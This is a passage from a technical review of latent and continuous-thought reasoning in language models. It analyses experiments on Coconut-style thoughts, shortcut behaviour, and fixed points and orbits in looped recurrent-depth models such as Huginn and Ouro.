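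Pretraining appears to cause at least part of this collapse. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the language model Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is higher when they spread more widely over the vocabulary. Entropy fell sharply in the last layers, however many tokens the mixture contained. Copies of the model saved during pretraining showed that this drop developed gradually. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with Coconut's method didn't remove the effect, but models trained from scratch on the graph task showed much less of it.

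High entropy alone is not evidence of parallel reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that a network with random weights spreads its predictions over the whole vocabulary, but it does so because it has learned nothing. A trained model might also combine two inputs and make one confident prediction. The test with 0.6 and 0.4 is more informative because it compares the mixture with each of its parts.

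The second token can sometimes matter. In one run, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top three tokens equal weight throughout the reasoning. QwQ-32B's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.1 per cent with ordinary text to 94.0 per cent, and its reasoning became about a quarter longer. If the model had used only the top token, the change should have made little difference. The extra tokens seem to have interfered with the reasoning without giving the model a useful second branch.

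Soft Thinking meets the coexistence condition at the input and for a few layers after it. It fails the other conditions because the next step follows one token, while the other token has little effect on the prediction and the model drops it without exploring where it leads. The overall results fit this account. Wu and colleagues tested three models of 32 billion parameters on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Average accuracy was 2.3 to 6.4 points lower with Soft Thinking than with sampled text. The sequence of top tokens closely resembled the text the model writes under greedy decoding.

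With random noise added to the mixing weights, accuracy recovered to 0.4 to 1.1 points above that of sampled text. The noise changes which token dominates, so the model can take a less probable path in a given run, much as it can when it samples words. This could plausibly explain the recovery even if the model doesn't follow several paths at once.

### Training mixtures into pretrained models

Later methods try to teach pretrained models to use such mixtures. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* that a model's last hidden states have a very different distribution from its token embeddings, so Coconut feeds the model inputs unlike those in its pretraining. Their method, Latent-SFT, cuts a written solution into segments and summarises the reasoning up to the end of each segment as a weighted mixture of token embeddings. Training requires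 each mixture to contain enough information for the model to write the rest of the solution. The model then learns to produce the mixtures itself, with random noise added to the targets to keep it from memorising them.

Latent-SFT outperformed fine-tuning on written solutions across six mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. Pretrained models can therefore learn to use mixed inputs productively. Deng, Pang and colleagues conclude from their analysis that the mixtures combine several lines of reasoning rather than merely compressing one. However, the training method builds each mixture from a single written solution, so it doesn't require the mixtures to combine several lines. In the example graph, a mixture of b and d could summarise two successive steps along one route, whereas a frontier after one hop would have to contain the alternatives a and b.

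*SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses "superposition" to refer to successive steps. Its system merges two consecutive tokens of a written chain into one input vector and predicts the next two tokens. If confidence in the second predicted token is below a threshold, the system falls back to producing one token at a time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a fairly permissive threshold, the average length of correct chains on the 500 mathematics problems fell from 494 steps to 315, while accuracy went from 72.4 to 73.0 per cent. Without the fallback, accuracy dropped to 55.6 per cent. The method makes written reasoning faster, but each vector holds neighbouring tokens from a single path, so it doesn't meet the coexistence condition for a search frontier.

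*MUX* (2026) makes a stronger claim about search. It trains models to predict combined token targets and argues that parallel search can emerge even when the training solutions are serial, as it did in the two-layer network. The method outperformed the other latent approaches in all 32 mathematical settings tested and beat strong written and latent methods on two search benchmarks. Those scores make it the most promising of the three methods for parallel search, but a model could also achieve them by packing more of a single path into each thought. Distinguishing parallel search from this compression would again require a test that removes single branches from a thought.

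## Shortcuts and pruning in fine-tuned latent reasoners

Removing the continuous thoughts from fine-tuned Coconut models has little effect on their accuracy on ProsQA but lowers it on arithmetic. Several groups have studied both cases, using Coconut and three newer methods that also start from a pretrained model and a set of written solutions.

The methods differ in how closely training ties each thought to a piece of text. Coconut's training scores only the text that follows the thoughts. CODI, a 2025 method from Shen and colleagues, trains a written reasoner alongside the latent one and pushes the two towards the same hidden state at the end of their reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that is trained to reconstruct the matching written step from each thought. CoLaR averages the vectors of several consecutive tokens in the written solution and trains each thought to match one of these averages.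 *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the supervision as weak in Coconut and CODI and strong in SIM-CoT and CoLaR.

### Logic questions that need no hidden steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models with six thoughts, then forced them to answer after zero to five. For each question, they measured the share of its reasoning a model needed before it settled on the answer it gives after all six. On ProsQA, Coconut needed none of its reasoning with either GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, while CODI needed an average of 4.0 per cent with GPT-2 and 0.7 per cent with Llama. On ProntoQA, every latent model needed less than 1 per cent. Models trained to write out their steps needed 75 to 98 per cent of them on ProsQA and about half on ProntoQA.

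The latent thoughts did not make the models more confident. On both logic tests, the final answer already had an average probability close to 1 before the first thought. This supports Dilgren and Wiegreffe's view that Coconut settles on an answer before any search through its thoughts could begin.

The comparison with written reasoning is a little unfair, since a model trained only on complete written solutions has never practised answering early. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that can answer in three modes: directly, in writing or through thoughts. All three modes learned from the same data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each mode:

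| Model | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, written | ProsQA, latent | GSM8k, direct | GSM8k, written | GSM8k, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| CODI, Llama | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 |

On ProsQA, the latent mode always scores within 0.4 points of the direct mode. The accuracy gain comes from the training, as Hao and colleagues' versions without thoughts had already suggested. A GPT-2 model trained only on questions and answers scored 76.0 per cent, while the direct mode of the three-mode Coconut model scored 94.2. The gain was smaller with CODI, whose direct mode in GPT-2 scored 79.8 per cent.

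Stopping a model early shows that it can answer without its thoughts, but it might still use them when they are available. Aswal and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 with activation patching. They ran the model on a question with a different answer, restored the hidden states from the original question at selected positions, and measured how much of the original prediction returned. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts recovered none of it, while restoring the question positions recovered a large part. The thoughts therefore had no measurable influence on the answer even when present.

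Cui and colleagues tried to destroy the thoughts instead. Once the latent steps had finished, they added random noise to a thought's embedding, with a standard deviation of 100 for each number in the vector. That makes the noise more than 100 times as long as a typical thought. With Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | ProsQA, % | ProsQA with noise, % | GSM8k, % | GSM8k with noise, % |
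|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 99.4 | 99.4 | 37.0 | 20.6 |
| CODI | 100.0 | 99.6 | 55.6 | 27.5 |
| SIM-CoT | 100.0 | 97.6 | 56.0 | 10.1 |
| CoLaR | 98.2 | 60.9 | 25.2 | 3.3 |
| Written reasoning | 90.6 | 0.4 | 61.7 | 0.0 |

On ProsQA, only CoLaR clearly depends on its thoughts. The contrast with written reasoning is less informative than it looks, because a model that had lost only its reasoning could still guess between the two candidates and be right half the time. The written-reasoning model's score of 0.4 per cent therefore means that the noise stopped it from naming either one. Cui and colleagues' description also suggests that the noise was applied to a single position, in which case a latent model could still have used its earlier thoughts. This hardly matters on ProsQA, because early stopping and patching support the same conclusion. On GSM8k, the 20.6 per cent that Coconut retains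 might come from those earlier thoughts or from answering directly. A Llama model trained only to answer directly scores about 30 per cent.

Cui and colleagues call this behaviour a shortcut and suggest that the models rely on surface cues in the questions. The experiments show only that the models bypass their latent thoughts, and a search within the ordinary layers would also explain that.

### Reading solutions in arithmetic

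On GSM8k, the thoughts do matter. With GPT-2, Coconut's answer settled after 69 per cent of the thoughts on average, and CODI's after 54 per cent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced every thought with the average thought for its position across other questions, which keeps the format and the usual scale of the vectors but removes anything specific to the question. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on the two logic tests, but on GSM8k it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI with GPT-2, and by 5.8 and 25.0 points with Llama. Aswal and colleagues also found, using patching, that restoring all the thoughts together recovered more of the original prediction in Coconut and CODI than restoring any other part of the sequence.

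Even on arithmetic, whether a model uses its thoughts depends on its training. Of the four three-mode models, only CODI with GPT-2 gained much from its thoughts on GSM8k (5.9 points). The other three gained less than one point or did worse with them. An ordinary Coconut model with GPT-2 scores 33.1 per cent, compared with 22.1 for the three-mode version, so practising direct answers may have kept the three-mode version from learning to use its thoughts well. Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model with mixed training stages scored 39.1 per cent without its thoughts, up from 30.8 with them. Its training included written solutions throughout, so it probably wrote out its steps instead.

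Where the thoughts matter, they often contain recognisable calculations. One GSM8k problem describes 3 crossword puzzles that take 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles that take 5 minutes each. Applying the logit lens to a Coconut model's thoughts yields 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the three steps in the expected solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this reading with a program that takes the ten most probable tokens at each thought and works backwards from the answer, checking that each step's inputs appear before its result.

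The program found a complete expected solution for 93 per cent of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, and for 65 to 71 per cent of those from the other three models. These figures count the numbers in the question as available inputs, which is reasonable because a model can attend to the question and doesn't need to copy numbers from it. If those numbers are not counted, the figures drop to 65 per cent for Coconut with GPT-2 and to 8 to 17 per cent for the others, whose thoughts mostly contain intermediate results. The success rate also depends on problem length, falling for Coconut with GPT-2 from 99 per cent on two-step problems to 38 per cent on five-step ones.

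A number decoded from a thought may not have been calculated there, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a further check on 460 problems. They changed one number in the question and checked whether the decoded intermediate result changed to the new correct value. For correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, every step of a decoded solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93 per cent of cases, and all three in 67 per cent. The decoded numbers therefore follow the calculation, although this test doesn't intervene on the thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite patching experiments by Cywiński and colleagues in which a CODI model needed the intermediate results in its thoughts to answer correctly. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also reports interventions on individual thoughts, which, according to Aswal and colleagues, showed that early thoughts act as hubs for the later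 computation.

These results look like one written solution compressed into fewer steps, but the decoding program searches for a known solution and doesn't count alternatives. As a control, it searched for solutions to other problems and found them in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases. Those solutions involve different numbers, so their rarity is weak evidence that the thoughts contain no wrong approaches to the problem at hand.

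Some thoughts do contain competing options. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she received $5 a week for 8 weeks and ended up with $100. Coconut's thoughts contained 40, the total allowance. The model answered 140, adding the 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it, but ranked the correct answer, 60, sixth. Across the four models, 24 to 36 per cent of wrong answers came with a complete correct solution among the decoded tokens. A right and a wrong way to finish can therefore coexist, but these results do not show the model developing both over several steps, as expanding a search frontier would require.

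In the crossword problem, a model could save a step by computing 30 and 40 in the same thought. This parallel arithmetic would be an advantage of latent reasoning, but it would not be breadth-first search, because the answer needs both numbers. The branches of a search are alternatives, and only one of them has to succeed.

The way thoughts influence one another fits this explanation. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models. On GSM8k this changed 10 to 20 per cent of answers, or more, in several of the models, and the effect depended on which thought they zeroed. They then measured how much changing one step shifted the predictions at each later step. In written reasoning most of the influence went to the next step, whereas in latent reasoning it often skipped to later steps, and in Coconut it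 frequently went from an early thought straight to the last. A breadth-first search that rebuilds its frontier in every round should show strong links between neighbouring steps, but a sum of separate products need not, since the 30 from the crosswords isn't used to work out the 40.

### A hundred continuations from one prefix

Cui and colleagues tested for parallel search on GSM8k by having models do part of their reasoning in latent thoughts and the rest in text. They chose Coconut with GPT-2 because it relied most on its latent thoughts. The standard version tended to jump straight to an answer when it had fewer latent thoughts than usual, so they retrained it with examples from earlier training stages mixed into the later ones. The retrained model wrote out the remaining steps as intended, and accuracy rose from 34.1 to 41.1 per cent.

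For each question they ran a prefix of one to five latent steps, then sampled 100 written continuations from it. The comparison model wrote its first one to five steps by greedy decoding and sampled the rest. Each cell gives the latent figure first, then the figure for text:

| Steps in the prefix | Distinct next steps | Distinct final answers | At least one of 100 right, % | Majority vote right, % |
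|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75 / 3.68 | 28.35 / 9.32 | 82.3 / 62.2 | 44.2 / 44.1 |
| 2 | 20.38 / 3.31 | 25.50 / 6.59 | 78.6 / 55.3 | 41.7 / 44.1 |
| 3 | 20.00 / 2.73 | 21.82 / 4.17 | 75.7 / 48.3 | 40.0 / 42.7 |
| 4 | 17.22 / 2.01 | 17.74 / 2.42 | 70.4 / 45.9 | 39.7 / 43.5 |
| 5 | 15.84 / 1.27 | 15.84 / 1.37 | 69.1 / 44.1 | 39.4 / 43.6 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that a thought can hold several possibilities but that the model doesn't search breadth-first. They argue that breadth-first search would keep adding possibilities as the prefix grew, so the decline after two steps shows that the model prunes some before exploring them properly.

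The number of next steps in a breadth-first search doesn't have to keep growing, and in a complete search of a small problem it would rise and then fall. In the example graph, the frontier contains two nodes after one hop, three after two and one after three, because some branches end. Only the set of all nodes reached so far can never shrink. Branches of an arithmetic problem also merge, since a solver who starts with the crosswords and one who starts with the sudokus know the same two numbers after two steps. Most school-level problems also end within a few steps. With five latent steps, the counts of next steps and final answers are both 15.84, presumably because the next thing the model writes is the answer.

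The counts may not measure how many paths a model tracks. Suppose a model gives one answer 80 per cent probability and splits the rest evenly among 100 stray numbers. A sample of 100 would contain about 19 different answers on average, even though the model had followed one line of reasoning. A model divided equally between two real solutions would produce only two. The number of distinct answers therefore mostly reflects how much probability the model gives to unlikely answers.

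There are signs of such a tail. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded one problem whose answer is 122, a Coconut model's other leading candidates included 142, 118 and 130, which look more like results of imprecise arithmetic than of different solution methods. A word problem also has a single right answer, so a completed search should leave one candidate, not sixteen. Sorting the sampled answers by the solution that would produce each one would help separate real alternatives from errors.

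Li and colleagues found the same ambiguity with yes-or-no questions. They selected questions on which repeated runs of a model gave both answers, and scored each thought by the probability of the less likely answer. When they scored the two answers in a fixed answer template, one dominated from early on. When they passed the thought through a separate probing prompt, both kept substantial support until the last step. The thoughts may retain information that the usual output doesn't reveal. But the selection ensured that the model was undecided on these questions, and it could support both "yes" and "no" without a separate chain of reasoning for each.

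The text baseline makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Its prefix is the same in all 100 runs, so the samples can differ only in the remaining steps. With five written steps fixed, at least one sample is right 44.1 per cent of the time, barely above the written model's 43.6 per cent with a single greedy answer. This is a fair test of which answers are still reachable from one fixed prefix, since the latent prefix is also the same every time, but it understates how widely written reasoning explores because it leaves out most of the variety that comes from sampling. A baseline that sampled from the first word would show how much of the 20-point difference at one step remains.

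The two models were also trained differently. After a thought, Coconut has to continue from a vector that it was never directly taught to produce, which could make its predictions less certain regardless of what the vector contains. A control with pause tokens and the same mixed stages would separate that effect from any benefit of continuous thoughts.

Majority voting suggests that the extra variety doesn't help the model choose the right answer. After one step, voting is right equally often with latent and written prefixes, and after five it is about four points worse with latent ones. Latent prefixes more often leave the right answer possible, but they seldom make it the most likely one. Even a small probability can give a high chance of at least one right sample, since an answer with a probability of 2 per cent appears at least once in 100 samples 87 per cent of the time.

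The fall in that same measure, from 82.3 per cent after one latent step to 69.1 per cent after five, is better evidence for pruning. A breadth-first search shouldn't lose the right branch as it goes deeper, so the model seems to be failing to retain it. But the model may instead be miscalculating, because each additional thought replaces a written calculation with a hidden one, and GPT-2 is less accurate at hidden arithmetic. To demonstrate pruning, researchers would have to identify a particular branch in one thought and show that it is missing from the next before the model has worked out where it leads.

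### Supervision and variety

Cui and colleagues argue that training involves a trade-off. Tying thoughts closely to written steps makes a model depend on them but leaves less room for alternatives, while looser training leaves more room and invites shortcuts. To compare the methods, they ran all the reasoning in thoughts, sampled 100 final answers per question and counted the distinct ones:

| Method | Supervision | Distinct answers, GPT-2 | Distinct answers, Llama |
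|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Coconut | weak | 15.84 | 10.0 |
| CODI | weak | 12.96 | 6.39 |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 13.57 | 7.46 |
| CoLaR | strong | 3.21 | 7.63 |

The first half of the argument has fair support. Under noise, CoLaR loses about two-fifths of its accuracy on ProsQA and more than four-fifths on GSM8k, and SIM-CoT loses more than CODI on GSM8k with either base model. The second half rests mainly on CoLaR with GPT-2. SIM-CoT gives more distinct answers than CODI with both base models, and CoLaR does too with Llama. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI has less variety because it relies more on shortcuts. That is plausible, but it means that strength of supervision alone doesn't predict how the methods rank on variety. CoLaR with GPT-2 is also the least accurate combination, at 18.4 per cent, and at least one of its 100 samples is right on only 23.3 per cent of questions. Because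 its few distinct answers are mostly wrong, they don't clearly show supervision suppressing good alternatives.

An experiment in their appendix weakens the trade-off further. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA with two changes to Coconut's training: they kept examples from earlier stages in the training data, and in the early stages they computed the loss on only the next step instead of the whole remaining solution. Neither change supervises the thoughts directly. With both changes, accuracy was 93.6 per cent normally and 4.4 per cent with noise, whereas models with only one of the changes stayed above 93 per cent with noise. So a fine-tuned model can learn to depend on its thoughts without matching each one to a text.

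The second change resembles the training of the two-layer models in which Zhu and colleagues found a parallel frontier, because those models also had to predict one node at a time. Hiding the final answer during the early stages may therefore matter as much as starting from random weights. The score of 4.4 per cent is well below guessing, so part of the drop probably comes from disrupted output. Cui and colleagues examined variety on GSM8k, so their results don't show whether this ProsQA model keeps a frontier or follows one path through its thoughts.

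### Swapping, averaging and zeroing thoughts

In larger models, too, the content of continuous thoughts had little effect on accuracy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, either with written reasoning or with five continuous thoughts. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and swapped the reasoning for one question with that for another. With written reasoning, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points and 53 to 75 per cent of answers changed. With continuous thoughts, accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points, although 8 to 23 per cent of answers changed.

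The swapped thoughts therefore had some effect, but they were about as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one. The test puts Coconut at a disadvantage. The models learned to use thoughts on chains of invented categories, but many exam questions mainly require knowledge, so the thoughts may have been of little use.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer the models by shifting hidden states in a direction associated with harmless requests. In two Llama models, shifting the written tokens changed the response to a harmful request in 50 and 58 per cent of cases, while shifting the latent thoughts changed it in 5 and 0 per cent. In a Qwen model the figures were almost equal, at 11.9 and 9.6 per cent. A written chain usually has many more tokens than the five latent thoughts, so part of the difference may come from shifting more positions. The experiment also concerns refusal, which need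 not involve search.

In a third set of tests, they trained a Coconut model on exam questions whose right answer was option C three-quarters of the time. On balanced questions, about 70 per cent of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 per cent after balanced training. They also trained a model on questions with a passage that hinted at the right answer. It scored close to 100 per cent when the hint was right, 13 per cent without a hint and almost zero when the hint was wrong. Coconut training doesn't protect a model from learning misleading cues. Without a written-reasoning model trained on the same biased data for comparison, it is unclear whether the continuous thoughts made the problem worse.

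Chess looks like a more promising place to find search. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on positions with written analyses in five parts, and replaced the first two parts with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries moves and receives a reward for legal and good ones, followed. Kshirsagar then replaced the contents of the four thought positions in several ways and measured the percentage of legal moves, first on 100 chess positions and later, for the final model, on 1,000:

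| Contents of the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After it | After it, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One fixed average vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Replacing the thoughts with an average or with random vectors made no statistically detectable difference. The thoughts were also nearly the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. The small remaining differences could still carry information about the board, but using the average removes them, and the model plays just as many legal moves. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the weights and made the model more robust to disruption, but didn't teach it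 to use its thoughts.

The result is weaker evidence about search than the choice of game suggests. The model still wrote the other three parts of its analysis before moving, so it could have done any necessary reasoning there. It also found the best move only about 10 per cent of the time, both before and after reinforcement learning. That is roughly the rate Kshirsagar estimates for random legal moves, so the model probably wasn't searching anywhere. All the figures come from a single training run.

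In the last row of the table, replacing the model's thoughts with zeros almost destroyed its ability to make a legal move, although it didn't depend on the content of those thoughts. An experimenter who had tried only zeros would have wrongly concluded that it did. The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' test with zeroed thoughts, and to any test that gives a model inputs very different from its training data. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) applies a sounder rule to four models that reason about images through hidden vectors. It tries several uninformative replacements, and if even one preserves accuracy, the model didn't need the original vectors to reach that score. For every model, at least one replacement preserved accuracy.

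By that rule, thoughts matter more in the mathematical model from *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*. Kshirsagar reports that its developers tested it on problems it had solved with the help of its latent steps, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent. Replacing the thought with zeros cut accuracy to 33.3 per cent, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19.0 points, and substituting a random vector of the right length lowered it by 9.5. The developers took the drop under zeros as evidence that the latent step contributes to solving the problems. The 9.5-point drop is a better guide to how much the content matters, because the random vector keeps the position and scale and removes only the information.

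## How the iterates of recurrent-depth models settle, circle or drift

In recurrent-depth models, where each pass overwrites the previous state, researchers have mostly studied the path the states follow from pass to pass. In Huginn, most paths settle at a single state, but Geiping and colleagues also found some that circled or drifted, and they suspected that these patterns contributed to the model's reasoning.

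### Inside Huginn

Huginn has only eight layers. Two opening layers produce the embedded text e, four make up the repeated block, and two are closing layers. With 32 passes through the block, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Each pass starts by joining the current state to the input. For each token, this gives a vector of 10,560 numbers, which a learned matrix reduces to 5,280, the model's normal width. The four layers then process the result and rescale it, so the state can't grow without limit. Geiping and colleagues compare the block to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, using both the latest guess and the data at each step. If the block received the input only as its starting state, all information about the input would have to survive in a state that every pass rewrites.

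Huginn's random starting state follows earlier research on recurrent networks, which found that a random start and repeated input help a network reach the same end state wherever it begins. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes at random during training. The average was 32, but most draws were lower and a few were much higher. To save memory, they traced prediction errors back through only the last eight passes.

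This training may indirectly reward a state that stops changing, though it doesn't do so directly. The model has to predict well after 20 passes and after 60, which is easier if the state changes little in between. In early trials, Geiping and colleagues also gave the block the number of the current pass as an input, but those models could not handle more passes than they had trained with.

### Fixed points, orbits and drifts

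A fixed point of the repeated block is a state s* that the block returns unchanged for a given input:

s* = R(e, s*)

A path converges if its states get ever closer to a fixed point. In an orbit, the states keep circling without settling. In a drift, they keep moving in roughly one direction. A block that acts on a single number can do all of these. Suppose each pass multiplies the state by a and then adds 3, starting from 0:

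| a | States | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, … | settles at 6 |
| −0.5 | 0, 3, 1.5, 2.25, … | settles at 2, alternating between sides |
| −1 | 0, 3, 0, 3, … | orbits |
| 1 | 0, 3, 6, 9, … | drifts |

The 3 plays the part of the input. It affects where the state settles, but a alone determines whether it settles.

For a state made of many numbers, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces *a*. It records how much each number in the next state changes when one number in the current state changes slightly. Near a fixed point, multiplying a small displacement by the Jacobian gives approximately the displacement one pass later. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which displacements in particular directions grow or shrink. Some eigenvalues come in pairs that also rotate the displacement, producing a spiral.

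The spectral radius is the largest of these factors in absolute value. If it is below 1, states that start close enough to the fixed point converge to it, but states that start farther away may not. If it is above 1, some small displacements grow.

### The paths of different tokens

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 passes, took the last state as an approximate end point, and measured how far each earlier state was from it. Different tokens settled at different speeds, although every token in a training sequence had gone through the same number of passes. One test prompt asked for help with making a bomb because someone at school had "really wronged" the user. The states settled most slowly on that phrase and at the start of the model's reply. The prompt ended in three dots, three identical tokens whose states behaved differently from one another. The state for "school" moved closer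 to its end point and further away again several times.

This distance always ends at zero because it is measured from the last state, so even a drifting state appears to approach an end point. The shape of the curve is more informative. If the state converges, the distance falls early and stays near zero. If it drifts, the distance falls steadily until the last pass, and if it orbits, the distance rises and falls.

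Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the states of all the tokens in a sequence and drew each token's path along the first six directions, in three two-dimensional plots. The states of many tokens converged, including those for the pieces of the name "Goethe" in a question about *Faust*. In a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelet", the state for "3" circled in all three plots. They often saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of the reply. The state for "wrong" in the bomb prompt drifted in one direction.

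When Huginn was restarted from up to five random states, each token's path soon reached the same fixed point or fell into the same orbit or drift. At least for these few tokens, the random start had no lasting effect, so it doesn't give Huginn the variety that sampling gives a written chain of thought.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that the orbits may work like the periodic patterns others have found in networks trained on arithmetic, and that a drift could let the model count its passes. They infer that the model is learning to reason in new ways by using the many dimensions of its state. The plots offer little support for this, because they show only a few chosen tokens in six of 5,280 dimensions, and nobody altered an orbit or a drift to see whether the answer changed. Even if the motion does contribute to reasoning, it may not be a search.

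### Cycles of layers

A path can also look circular for a simpler reason. The state changes after every layer of the block, even when a complete pass leaves it where it was. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, prove that once the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it has a fixed point of its own. Take a block with two layers, the first of which adds 3 while the second halves the result. From a start of 11, the states are:

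| Pass | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Limit | 6 | 3 |

In the limit, the state is always 6 after the first layer and 3 after the second. Plotting the state after every layer therefore shows a cycle, but plotting it only after each complete pass shows a single point. At that stage the layers' attention patterns also repeat exactly, so another pass does the same computation and gets the same result.

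Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's state only after complete passes and it still circled, so its orbits are not the cycle through the layers that occurs within each pass. Blayney and colleagues repeated the plot for the omelet problem and added the states after the layers in between, which also orbited. The full path therefore contains one cycle through the four layers on every pass and a slower one that takes many passes.

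### How often states fail to settle

Blayney and colleagues compared four looped language models on 256 arithmetic problems from GSM8k. The retrofitted Llama is an ordinary pretrained model that its developers converted into a looped one, while the other three had loops from the start. As before, the state after pass 128 served as the approximate end point:

| Model | Layers in the block | Usual passes in training | Receives the input at every pass | Long-run behaviour |
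|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | yes | settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | no | drifts |

An average over many tokens can hide a few that orbit, so Blayney and colleagues also classified every token in the GSM8k test set. They calculated the cosine similarity between the state after each pass and the final state. A token counted as settled if the similarity was at least 0.95 on 90 per cent of passes. Otherwise, a program looked for a regular swing, which it labelled an orbit, or a steady trend, which it labelled a drift. For Huginn, the result depended on the text that came before the question:

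| Text before the question | Tokens that did not settle, % | Questions with at least one such token, % |
|---|---|---|
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| One sentence about helping with mathematics | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Nearly all the exceptions in the first row were orbits. That row uses the same introductory text as the original orbit plots, so Geiping and colleagues happened to use the text with which orbits are most common. The retrofitted Llama had almost no exceptions with any of the four texts.

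Blayney and colleagues chose their cut-offs by looking at example paths, and they warn that the percentages vary a good deal with that choice, although orbits and drifts remained rare throughout. The test for settling is lenient. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so a state could circle forever within that angle and still count as settled. A path that settles slowly could also be mistaken for an orbit, because a spiral that shrinks by 1 per cent per pass still has 28 per cent of its original width after 128 passes.

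The figures therefore show that wide orbits are rare, but give less evidence about narrow ones. About 97 per cent of the questions contained no unsettled token even with the long description, so wide orbits don't seem necessary for Huginn to process an arithmetic question.

### What keeps a loop stable

Ouro differs from the other three models in several ways, including how few passes it had in training. To isolate the cause of its drift, Blayney and colleagues looped different versions of an untrained 12-layer network with and without repeated input. Every version was unstable without repeated input, but most settled with it. The exceptions were those that rescaled their vectors as Ouro does, which remained unstable.

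One of the unstable versions appeared to settle when measured by cosine similarity. Its state vector kept getting longer, so each pass changed its direction less and less. The same error could occur in any study that compares only the directions of states.

A simplified version of the loop partly explains why repeated input helps. It splits each pass into three parts:

next state = A × state + B × input + contribution of the layers

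In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the old state passes through unchanged. This makes A equal to 1, the value at which the single number in the earlier table drifted. A model with repeated input first combines the state and the input, and the matrix that does this can shrink the old state. Blayney and colleagues prove that in a very wide network the usual random starting weights give A a spectral radius below 1. After training, the radius was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models.

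The value measured in Huginn was 0.24, but the simplified equation doesn't strictly apply there because Huginn rescales its state after every layer. The equation is incomplete for the other models too, because it omits the layers' own contribution, which can also push the state away from a fixed point.

In a second experiment, Blayney and colleagues tested the shrinking directly by training small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced A. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing in tests with more passes, and the model's predictions got worse beyond 16 passes. With lower values of ρ, the size of the state and the quality of the predictions stayed steady up to 128 passes.

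All of these models, including the unstable one, received their input at every pass, so repeated input isn't enough to make a model stable. The model also has to shrink its old state. Without the repeated input, the state would gradually lose the question as it shrank.

This also fits a result from Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*. They added opening and closing layers like Huginn's to a small looped model, but fed the embedded text into the block only once. The extra layers made almost no difference to the model's stability.

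### Small steps

A state that moves less on each pass has not necessarily settled. Blayney and colleagues found that the difference between Ouro's successive states keeps shrinking to a low level, although the states never reach a fixed point. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on behave this way. They shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The first 128 steps add up to about 5.4, and the next 128 add another 0.7.

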